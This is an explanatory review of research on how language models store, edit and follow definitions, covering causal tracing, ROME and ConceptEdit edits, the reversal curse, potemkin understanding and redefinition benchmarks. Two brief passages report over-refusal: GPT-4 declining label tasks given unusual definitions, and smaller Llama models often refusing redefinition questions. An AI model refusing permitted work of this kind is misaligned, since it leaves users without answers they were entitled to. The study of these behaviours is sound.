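Models trained to reason at length can make the opposite error by following textbook logic where ordinary speakers would not. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 short arguments. One starts from the premise that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that, if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. Classical logic counts this as valid because it treats any "if" statement with a false first part as true. Most people would reject it because the car has nothing to do with the sum. The reasoning models almost always accepted arguments of this form.

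Asking the models to use common sense moved their answers only partway towards everyday judgements. The researchers assigned the everyday labels themselves, based on work in logic and linguistics, so the study doesn't measure how many people would agree with them.

These arguments also show that "valid" has more than one definition. A model that accepts the argument about the blue car correctly applies the classical meaning of "if", which differs from the everyday one. If accepting the argument is a mistake, the model has used the wrong definition for the question.

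### Believable because of what the words mean

Bertolazzi and colleagues built their syllogisms from ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, or sedans, cars and vehicles. Most of the plausible conclusions are therefore statements like "Some dogs are canines", which are arguably true because of what the words mean, and none are observations like "Some cars have radios". The experiments contrast logical form with accepted truth, so they don't show whether a model separates definitions from observations.

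A modified version could test this by using the same logical forms with both kinds of conclusion, such as "Some triangles have three sides" and "Some cars have radios". The researchers would need to match the conclusions for how confidently the model accepts them without the premises. A difference in the content effect would then suggest that the model treats definitional truths differently from other accepted truths.

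Using conclusions that are true by meaning also makes some of the models' errors debatable. If dogs exist, "Some dogs are canines" cannot be false while "dog" and "canine" keep their meanings. So no situation could make the premises true and the conclusion false, even when the argument's form is invalid. Someone who considers the meanings of words when judging what follows might reasonably accept the argument, just as people infer "He is unmarried" from "He is a bachelor". This could explain why Qwen2.5-32B accepted some of the invalid arguments, but not why it rejected 39% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, since those are valid whether or not word meanings are considered.

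## Where definitions are stored and what changing one changes

Steering alters a model's hidden states only while the model processes a text. Editing changes the model's weights, so researchers can use it to test whether a definition learned in training is a governing one. The best-known editing tools come from work on single facts, such as a building's location.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing* to find which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. The method compares three runs of one sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle":

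1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at a chosen token and layer.

The effect of that hidden state is the probability that it recovers:

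IE = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

IE stands for "indirect effect". Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the model carries the information.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to where the model predicts the next word.

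### Writing a new fact into one layer

They tested this idea with an editing method called ROME, for "rank-one model editing". It treats a weight matrix W inside one MLP block as a memory. When the block receives a list of numbers k that represents a subject (the *key*), W returns another list, Wk, that carries what the model associates with it (the *value*). Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

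1. Find the key k\*. The researchers run the model on the name after 50 short random openings and average the numbers that reach W at the name's last token.
2. Find a new value v\*. They search for an output of the block that makes the model continue the sentence with "Paris", without changing any weights yet.
3. Change W so that it returns v\* when it receives k\*:

   Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

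C summarises the keys that the layer receives when the model reads a sample of Wikipedia. If we multiply Ŵ by k\*, the last part of the formula cancels to 1, which leaves Wk\* + v\* − Wk\*, or v\*. For another key k, the output moves by the same list of numbers, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Suppose C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) then keeps its old value, and one with the key (0.5, 1) gets half the change. An edit can therefore also change the values of subjects with similar keys.

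The search for v\* is also meant to keep the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the Space Needle remains a tower when the edit moves it to Paris. This makes sense for a change of location but gets in the way of a change of definition, because someone who redefines "publisher" wants the predictions after "publisher is a" to change.

### Giving concepts the wrong definitions

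*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied these tools to definitions. Its benchmark, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances, mostly from DBpedia, a structured database built from Wikipedia. Each edit gives a concept the definition of another concept, from the same broad class or a different one. For example, "military person" gets the definition of "jockey" in the same-class edit and the definition of "settlement" in the different-class edit.

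Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with "publisher", initially defined as a company that prints and distributes printed or electronic media. Before the edit, the model should classify Victoria University Press as a publisher. The edit then trains the model to complete "The definition of publisher is" with a new definition, such as "very tall building". The researchers check whether the model gives the new definition in response to twenty other wordings, and whether its definition of an unrelated concept is unchanged. Finally, they ask again whether Victoria University Press is a publisher. The model should now answer "no", since the press is not a tall building.

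The table shows average results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, with replacement definitions from the same broad class. MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. Fine-tuning here means ordinary further training of one MLP layer.

| Method | Gives new definition | Gives it when reworded | Unrelated definitions unchanged | Fall in old instances accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
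| Fine-tuning | 100% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.7 points |
| ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% | 32.7 points |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 30.8 points |

Fine-tuning was the most effective method for making the model state the new definition, but the least effective for changing what it counted as an instance. Results were similar when the replacement definition came from a different class (0.4 points for fine-tuning, 34.5 for ROME). The 100% figure slightly overstates success because it comes from scoring the definition token by token. When the model wrote its definitions freely after fine-tuning, GPT-4 judged 366 of them close to the new definition and 71 still close to the old one.

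ROME's effect on instances was 23 points in GPT-2 XL, 14 in GPT-J and 11 in Mistral 7B. In GPT-J, fine-tuning had a larger effect than ROME, at 19 points. So the contrast between the two methods in the table holds for LLaMA-2 but not for every model.

The instance test also has flaws that make the edits look less effective than they may be. Its prompt begins with two worked examples, and in one of them FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, is assigned to the category "publisher". When "publisher" is the edited concept, the old meaning therefore appears in the prompt just before the question about it. Some old instances may also satisfy the new definition. For example, one edit redefines "beach volleyball player" as a prospective recipient of an award or position, and many volleyball players fit that description.

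### Losing the old meaning without gaining the new one

If ROME removes a third of a concept's old instances, it might have partly installed the new definition, or it might just have weakened the model's understanding of the word. ConceptEdit's instance score doesn't distinguish between the two because it only counts what leaves the category, so a model that answered "no" to every question about publishers would score very well.

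*RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) added the missing test of whether the model accepts instances of the new definition. If "publisher" now means a very tall building, the Empire State Building should count as a publisher. A model that had fully adopted the new definitions would reject nearly all the old instances and accept nearly all the new ones. After ROME edits, LLaMA-2-7B rejected 41% of the old instances but accepted only 19% of the new ones. When the replacement definition came from a different class, it rejected 44% of the old instances and accepted 12% of the new ones.

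The edit therefore seems better at making the model reject a word's old instances than at making it accept new ones. Its side effects were fairly limited, since about nine in ten judgements about unrelated concepts stayed the same. Niu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they kept the new definitions outside the model and inserted them into the prompt when needed: the model accepted 46% of the new instances but rejected only 18% of the old ones.

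Scores for accepting new instances mean little by themselves. After one type of edit, GPT-2 XL accepted 98% of the new instances but still accepted more than 99% of the old ones, so it answered "yes" to almost everything.

Changes to a definition usually leave most of its instances in place, but both benchmarks test wholesale replacements. When the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006, only Pluto lost its status among the nine planets. *RelEdit* opens with a similar case, a broader definition of "gender" that adds non-binary people and still covers men and women. A model that handled such a change properly would revise a few instances and leave most alone.

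### Separate storage or an idle sentence

The fine-tuning result has two possible explanations. The model may store definitions separately from instances, so that changing the definition of "publisher" doesn't change what it has stored about Victoria University Press. Or the definition may be only a sentence that the model has learned to complete, and may never have affected what the model classifies as a publisher. Under either explanation, the model would repeat the new definition but classify as before.

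The two accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar cases. Suppose a researcher describes an unnamed company that prints and sells novels, and asks whether it is a publisher. The model has no memory of this company. If it applies a separately stored definition to new cases, the edit should change its answer, even if its answer about Victoria University Press stays the same. If the model doesn't use the defining sentence to classify anything, the edit should change neither answer.

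ConceptEdit can't settle the matter, because the researchers kept instances that the model already recognised. Plenty of people know that Victoria University Press is a publisher without having applied a definition to it, and a model can learn this from text in the same way. The researchers had a good reason to choose familiar instances, since a change in how the model classifies an instance is visible only if the model recognised it beforehand. But this choice means the test measures memory as much as classification.

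ConceptEdit also can't show whether definitions and empirical regularities change independently. The fact that a particular press is a publisher concerns only that company, and none of the questions are about what publishers are usually like.

### Moving a thing to another category

An edit can also move a thing into a new category to test whether the model then gives it that category's properties. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 such edits to Llama 2 7B. For example, if a cobra is recategorized as a dog, the model should say that it barks and plays fetch. The edit mentions only the new category, so the model has to infer these properties.

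After editing with ROME, the model gave the new category in 78% of cases. On questions about properties that should have changed as a result, it chose the right answer only 43% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. With fine-tuning, the figures were 98% for the category and 23% for the properties. ConceptEdit also found that the method that best taught the edited sentence had the least effect on what should follow from it.

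Nineteen people answered the same kind of question with 86% accuracy. Their instructions asked them to imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog, so they are more fairly compared with the unedited model given a similar instruction in its prompt than with an edited model. The unedited model scored 47% with that prompt.

ROME may have been at a disadvantage in both studies because they used its default settings, which presumably included the objective of preserving the model's predictions after "cobra is a" or "publisher is a".

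*TAXI* tests both definitional and typical properties. Being a mammal follows from being a dog, for example, but tail-wagging is only typical of dogs. Powell and colleagues report one score for both kinds. The published questions would be enough to score them separately, which would show whether changing a subject's category in a model carries over the new category's definitional properties more reliably than its typical ones.

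### Many edits in a row

In all these experiments, the researchers made one edit at a time and restored the original model after each. When edits accumulate, edited definitions deteriorate faster than edited facts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, used ROME to make ConceptEdit's changes to LLaMA-2 one after another. The model gave the new definitions with 55% accuracy after 50 edits and 10% after 200. Its scores on general tasks such as answering questions had also collapsed. Factual edits did similar damage more slowly.

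The gap persists with newer methods. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* traces the damage to the way successive changes distort the edited matrix. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that avoids much of this distortion by rotating the matrix instead of adding to it. After 4,000 edits with this method, Llama 3 8B gave the right answer for 99% of factual edits but only 79% of definitions. The best earlier method reached 90% and 70%, and ROME scored zero on both.

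Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to conceptual knowledge being more abstract, but length is a simpler explanation. A definition in ConceptEdit averages 13 tokens, while a typical factual edit changes a short answer such as the name of a city, so an edit to the same matrix has to produce more text. Editing equally long descriptions of individual people or places would show whether being a definition matters apart from length.

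### What tracing shows about definitions

Wang and colleagues looked for separate storage more directly by running causal tracing on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. They compared prompts about what type of thing an instance is with a prompt about the definition of "publisher". For the instances, MLP blocks mattered on the early tokens and attention blocks at the end, which resembled the pattern for facts. For the definition, both kinds of block mattered early on. When a prompt contained both the instance and the concept, the strongest attention effects moved to the first ten layers.

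The main analysis covers only this concept, although the results for a second, "school", looked similar. The prompts also differ in more than the kind of knowledge they require. One is completed with a category and the other with a whole definition, and the noise is added to a name in one and to a common noun in the other. Tracing a prompt such as "Publishers usually have" would at least show whether definitions differ from regularities about the same concept.

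If attention does carry part of a concept's meaning, that might explain why edits confined to MLP blocks fail to transfer to instances. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) similarly found that attention layers as well as MLP layers store knowledge of relations, the middle term in facts of the form "subject, relation, object". It attributed the poor results of editing relations to methods that leave attention layers unchanged.

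This explanation assumes that the best place to edit a piece of knowledge is where tracing finds it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. Tracing located many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at several layers, used ROME to edit the fact at those layers, and compared the tracing effect with how well the edits worked.

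The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was no relationship.

The 94.7% figure is less remarkable than it sounds. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must come from that one layer. This still supports the main point, because an editor could succeed at almost any layer, whatever tracing had found. One likely reason is that each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh the other layers without removing their contributions.

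A successful edit to the definition of "publisher" at some layer doesn't show that the model had stored the definition there. The edit may have added a new definition without removing the old one, which would be consistent with a model that recites one definition and classifies by another.

### From a definition to a word

Tracing can still show how a model processes a definition. In *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024) used a reverse-dictionary task, in which the model reads a definition and supplies the word. They fine-tuned GPT-J on dictionary entries, then traced the definitions it got right, adding noise to the definition instead of to a name.

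The most influential MLP outputs fell into two groups. One was in the earliest layers, mainly at words close in meaning to the answer. For "the boundary of a surface", which defines "edge", the strongest effect was at "boundary". The other group was around layers 17 to 19 of 28 and mattered more when no single word in the definition made the answer obvious. The influential attention outputs clustered around layers 16 to 18 and were nearly all at the last token, where the model combines the information it has gathered.

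Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the model assembles the concept in stages rather than looking up the definition as a single item. The same patterns appeared in a Spanish model and for both nouns and verbs. They also appeared when ChatGPT reworded the definitions, although this check used only the 42% of rewordings that the model still got right. A model that held the meaning independently of the wording should have got more of them right.

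Aljaafari and colleagues note that this pattern resembles what others have found for facts, with early processing at the content words and later processing at the end of the sentence. They did not trace factual descriptions such as "the city where the Space Needle stands" for comparison, but the similarity suggests that a model may use much the same mechanisms to get from that description to "Seattle" as from "the boundary of a surface" to "edge".

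### The reversal curse

A reverse dictionary relies on definitions holding in both directions, which most regularities don't. If a bachelor is an unmarried man, then an unmarried man is a bachelor, but grandmothers having grey hair doesn't mean that people with grey hair are grandmothers. A system that had learned a sentence as a definition should be able to use it in both directions.

Language models that learn a statement in one direction often can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person directed a certain film. The models could name the film when asked about the person, but when asked who had directed the film, they did no better than if they had never seen the statement. The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent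 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

The training objective helps to explain this. In a consistent system of probabilities, the two directions are linked:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

A model trained on "A is B" is trained only to predict B after A. This need not change its predictions for sentences that begin with B, because those are different strings of tokens.

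ConceptEdit's edits are also one-way, since they train the model to go from "publisher" to a definition. This could explain a failure to call a tall building a publisher when asked what it is. It is a weaker explanation for failures on the benchmark questions, which already contain the word "publisher". The model could answer these by going from the word to its new definition and comparing that with what it has learned about Victoria University Press, but it evidently doesn't do this reliably.

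The reversal curse also matters less for familiar definitions than for new ones. Training text contains common definitions in both orders, with the word first in dictionaries and the definition first in crossword clues, so a model can learn each direction separately. Its success with "bachelor" in both directions is therefore poor evidence that it treats the definition as reversible. A new definition is a better test if the training text gives it in only one order.

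Later work has found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. This gives the model practice in the reverse direction but doesn't teach it in general that "is" can run both ways. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models generalise more flexibly, including to reversals, from statements in the prompt than from the same statements learned by fine-tuning. A model that can't reverse a definition stored in its weights may therefore easily reverse one given in the prompt.

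## Stating, applying and following a definition

Fine-tuning taught LLaMA-2 to state a new definition of "publisher" but barely changed what the model counted as a publisher. In unedited models too, the ability to state a definition can differ from the ability to apply it. Researchers have also tested a third ability, following a new definition, which requires the model to set aside a meaning it learned in training.

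### Why a correct definition proves less for a model

Someone who can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can probably recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make that mistake both when stating the definition and when writing haikus.

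They call a set of questions a *keystone* if only people who understand the concept answer all of them correctly. In their notation, an interpretation f assigns 1 to every string that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other relevant string, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

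A language model might interpret a concept in a way that no person does. It could then answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other uses of the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were said to be only façades. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote lines that didn't rhyme when asked to follow it. It then seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

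The argument overestimates how reliably people apply definitions. Lupyan found that people who can state a rule don't always apply it, so a correct definition isn't perfect evidence of understanding in humans either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how well people do on their tasks.

### What a failure rate of 0.55 means

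Their benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then counted how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% |
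| Generation | Write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

Classification has the highest published rate but the smallest share of wrong answers, because the rates are not all on the same scale. Classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get half the questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong classifications so that guessing would score 1, which turns 27.5% into 0.55. They didn't rescale the other two tasks.

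Some of the failures have little to do with the definition. One game theory task asks the model to generate a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A model could apply the definition of Pareto optimality correctly to a finished table and still fail to construct such a table. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but they had only one attempt per concept. Rhyme and metre are hard because a model that reads text as tokens has no direct access to how words sound.

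Other errors may be disagreements about the right answer. To test whether models could classify psychological biases, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the label followed the majority. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, got about 41% of these classifications wrong, but only 9% of those in game theory, where the concepts are mathematical. Applying the definition of "catastrophizing" takes much more judgement than applying that of a zero-sum game, so the difference in error rates may be due as much to the concepts as to the model.

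Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether a definition is too weak a keystone. They required a model to classify several examples correctly as well, then checked whether it could answer all ten further questions about the concept correctly. The extra requirement improved the results only modestly. But this is a severe standard, since a model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

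### Inconsistent answers and consistent mistakes

A model may misapply a concept because its understanding is stable but mistaken, or because it has no stable understanding at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether the text it had written was an example. They doubled the share of answers that contradicted the model's original label, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means chance.

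GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61, so each contradicted itself on almost a third of its own examples. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were far more consistent. They scored 0.03 and 0.04, and contradicted themselves on about one example in fifty.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherent concepts and not just mistaken ones. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which almost never contradicted itself but still got about 23% of the classification questions wrong. Either its mistakes are mostly consistent, or the examples it wrote were easier to classify than those in the benchmark.

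A second automatic test gives a different ranking. After answering a benchmark question correctly, a model writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers in separate queries. In one case, Claude was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but rejected this answer when grading it. The average failure rate, again doubled, was 0.62, so the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. o3-mini scored 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46.

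The researchers call this second rate a lower bound because a model that misunderstands a concept may also approve its own wrong answers. But the rate also counts disagreements caused by arithmetic slips or ambiguous questions as failures to understand the concept, so it is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if such cases are rare.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models misapply concepts they can define. But they show that a model's ability to state a definition is weak evidence that the definition governs how the model applies the concept.

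### When larger models did worse

An early test of whether a model can follow a new definition came from a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The task, submitted by Xudong Shen, told the model to redefine π as 462 and asked for the first digit of π. The model had to choose between 4, which follows from the new definition, and 3, the first digit of π's usual value. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported the task among the contest's winners.

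The smallest model in every family did better than chance, but in more than half the families the largest model scored at or below chance. These included Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest models tested. Shen hypothesized that larger models become more confident in the usual meaning of a symbol and so have more trouble overriding it.

The same thing happened with computer code. In the programming language Python, `print` displays something on the screen and `len` gives its length. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) put this line at the top of a program:

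`len, print = print, len`

The line swaps the names `len` and `print`, so `len` now displays things and `print` measures their length. To display the length of x, a programmer must now write `len(print(x))`. Models preferred `print(len(x))`, which would be correct in nearly every other program. According to the paper's abstract, some models became more confident in the wrong answer as they got larger.

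Python is a good place to test definitions because the swap fully determines what each name does from then on, and anyone can run the program to check. But both tests measured which of two continuations a model ranked higher, and that ranking also depends on how common the words are. As in the example of the brake that hands out parking tickets, a phrase's familiarity can outweigh the information the model has encoded about its meaning.

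### Constants, units and the size of the Earth

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the π task to 15 constants and a range of units, and tested 19 models. Some redefinitions assign a new number, such as 4.5, 500 or −10 for π, while others substitute another constant, such as Planck's constant for π. The questions range in difficulty from giving the first digit of π, to multiplying π by 3, to calculating the surface area of the Earth.

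The researchers counted how often a model *anchored*, meaning that it gave the answer that would have been correct without the redefinition. On the hardest questions with the hardest swaps, anchoring rose with size in the Llama family:

| Model | Right answer, no redefinition | Anchored, free answer | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 80% | 33% | 73% |
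| Llama 405B | 73% | 53% | 93% |

Each figure comes from only 15 questions, so 93% is 14 of them. Larger models answer more of the original questions correctly, which gives them more answers to anchor to, but this doesn't explain the whole trend. The 405B model answered slightly fewer correctly than the 70B model and still anchored more.

A bigger problem is that anchoring is arguably correct on some of the hardest questions. Redefining the symbol π doesn't change the size of the Earth. The question about its surface area doesn't mention π, so a careful reader could give the usual answer of 510 million square kilometres and add that the formula now needs a different symbol. Likewise, redefining √2 doesn't change the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of 5. We would expect these answers from a system that separates what a word means from how the world is, but Stringli and colleagues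 count them as failures to follow the redefinition.

On the easiest questions, which name the redefined constant, the trend with size was much less regular. With the hardest swaps, the three Llama models anchored in 20%, 33% and 27% of their free answers. In the Mistral family, the largest model still anchored most, at 67%. When the redefinition instead set a constant to an unrealistic number, such as −10 for π, Llama 405B never anchored on the easiest questions.

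Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, and examples of correctly handled redefinitions worked better for most models. Turning on extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet made little difference. Smaller models were more likely to refuse the task. Refusals made up an average of 56% of Llama 8B's wrong free answers, but 1% of Llama 405B's.

### Changing what a label means

People who use language models to sort text often supply their own definitions of the labels. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) tests whether these definitions determine how the models sort. One of its four tasks uses pairs of sentences and three labels: "entailment" if the second sentence must be true given the first, "contradiction" if it cannot be, and "neutral" if it might be. The study matched the three definitions to the three labels in all six possible ways,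 only one of which is correct.

Mohammadi and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct arrangement and averaged 0.74 with the five wrong ones. The researchers take drops like this as a sign that models generally put the supplied definitions ahead of what they learned in training.

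GPT-4's scores on this task suggest the opposite, that it mostly ignored the definitions. The paper's worked example indicates that answers were always scored against the original labels, so a model that followed a swapped definition would lose marks. If GPT-4 had followed every definition it was given, each of its answers would match the original label in two of the six arrangements, and with equally common labels its scores would average 0 over all six. Since it scored 0.83 on the correct arrangement, the other five would have to average −0.83/5, or about −0.17. A model that ignored the definitions would score 0.83 every time. GPT-4 scored 0.74, which is far closer to 0.83 than to −0.17.

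The supplied definitions mattered more where the labels had less settled meanings. When GPT-4 sorted mental health posts into four kinds of well-being, such as "social" and "spiritual and emotional", swapping the definitions cut its score from 0.35 to 0.17. If the four labels were equally common, 0.17 is about halfway between the scores expected from ignoring the definitions and from following them.

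In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 plainly wrong definitions, for instance that a "contradiction" is a case where the second sentence must be true. GPT-4 declined to answer. That may be the most useful response if the user has made a mistake, but it is the wrong one if the user intends to use the word that way.

### Toxicity by different rules

Whether a message is "toxic" depends on the rules being applied. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five collections of online messages, each with its own definition. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), they explain that "You are awful at this" could count as toxic in an online game, but not under a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a protected group.

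The models did respond when the researchers replaced a collection's definition with one from elsewhere. Narrow definitions led them to label too few messages as hate speech, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest led them to label too many, by 9 to 13 points. Their stated confidence hardly changed, averaging 87% with no definition and between 85% and 91% with the various definitions, so it did not indicate when a definition was wrong for the task.

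The correct definition raised average accuracy only slightly, from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across the types of improved prompt, the models corrected 34.8% of the mistakes they had made without help. Since accuracy rose so little, the prompts must also have turned many right answers into wrong ones. Mistakes made with more than 90% confidence were the hardest to correct, and the models fixed only 20.8% of them.

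Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to a collection's official definition. Models whose explanations were closer did better on that collection (a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for differences between collections). The correlation was still positive when the prompt contained the official definition. If that definition had fully governed the model's answers, the model's own idea of toxicity should not have mattered. The correlation may simply reflect general ability, since a more capable model may both write better explanations and classify more accurately. The analysis did not control for this.

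The human labels may also be unreliable. One supposedly wrong definition, from a study of comments on Fox News, gave slightly higher accuracy (82.6%) than the right ones. The labellers may not have followed the official definitions closely, in which case some of the models' "mistakes" were correct applications of the definition.

### Following a definition in 2026

Results from recent models show that larger models need not be worse at following redefinitions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reused the redefinition items from the 2022 contest. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the 1,244 items, and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition changed their answers.

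DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0% of the items, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. So not every 2026 model has this ability. The items have also been public since at least 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them.

The two GPT models, then, seldom have trouble following a definition in the prompt. Wu and Xiao were more interested in cases where the prompt doesn't include the definition. A *local definition* is a meaning that one document or community gives to a term, as when gamers use "tank" for a player who absorbs damage to protect a team. Systems that answer questions about long documents often show the model only a few retrieved passages. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29–44% of the time.

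### Familiar words cause the most errors

To control what the models could already know, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were made-up words, and some were ordinary words in their usual sense. The models answered four-option questions about passages that used these terms, without seeing the definitions. The error rates were:

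| | GPT-6-astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Made-up words | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Words in their usual sense | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Models made fewer errors on made-up words than on words whose ordinary meaning pointed to the wrong answer, so unfamiliarity was not the main problem. With a made-up word, a model has only the passage to go on, and the passage is often enough.

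The model never saw a definition, so these errors are not failures to follow one. A human reader without the definition might make the same mistakes. But a good reader might also notice that something was missing, so Wu and Xiao looked for signs of doubt in DeepSeek V4 Flash. They asked it each question ten more times, with some randomness in its answers. For 74 of its 168 initial errors on the redefined common words, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, and for 110 (65%) the wrong answer still won a majority vote.

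They then used AUROC to measure how well signs of doubt separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones. For redefined common words, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.557 and low stated confidence scored 0.463, both statistically indistinguishable from chance. For made-up words, low stated confidence scored 0.715. The model's confidence therefore gives some warning of wrong answers about unknown words, but not about familiar words that a document redefines.

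Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy across all three kinds of term from 69.9% to 96.6%. It fixed 209 of the 229 errors and introduced only six. Supplying the model's own explanation of each term instead, written without seeing the source, raised accuracy only to 70.8%, because it fixed 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones.

The 96.6% may be so much higher than the 63.0% on the older redefinition items because the two figures come from different versions of DeepSeek Flash, and because a trading desk's special use of a word conflicts less with ordinary knowledge than a π of 462 does. The right option in the newer questions also often shared words with the definition, which offered a shortcut. But among 180 questions that a check for shared words didn't flag, the definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, so the shortcut explains only a small part of the improvement.

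These questions come closer to testing for a governing definition than asking for the first digit of π does, because the model has to use the definition to work out a consequence of the local meaning, such as what a rule covers.

### The "Trademarks" clause

Wu and Xiao's main example from a real contract is a distribution agreement, which works as follows:

1. The agreement defines "Trademarks" as the trademarks and trade names identified in Exhibit A, a list attached to the contract.
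2. Another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about any unauthorised use of the Trademarks.
3. The question asks whether the distributor must report another company's confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A.
4. The name is not on the list, so it is not one of the Trademarks, and the stored answer is that the clause doesn't require a report.

GPT-5.6-terra answered this question incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause, where the ordinary meaning of "trademarks" suggests a broader duty, but correctly once it had the definition. The capital T suggests that the contract defines the word, and a lawyer would look for the definition. The multiple-choice format didn't let the model look anything up or decline to answer.

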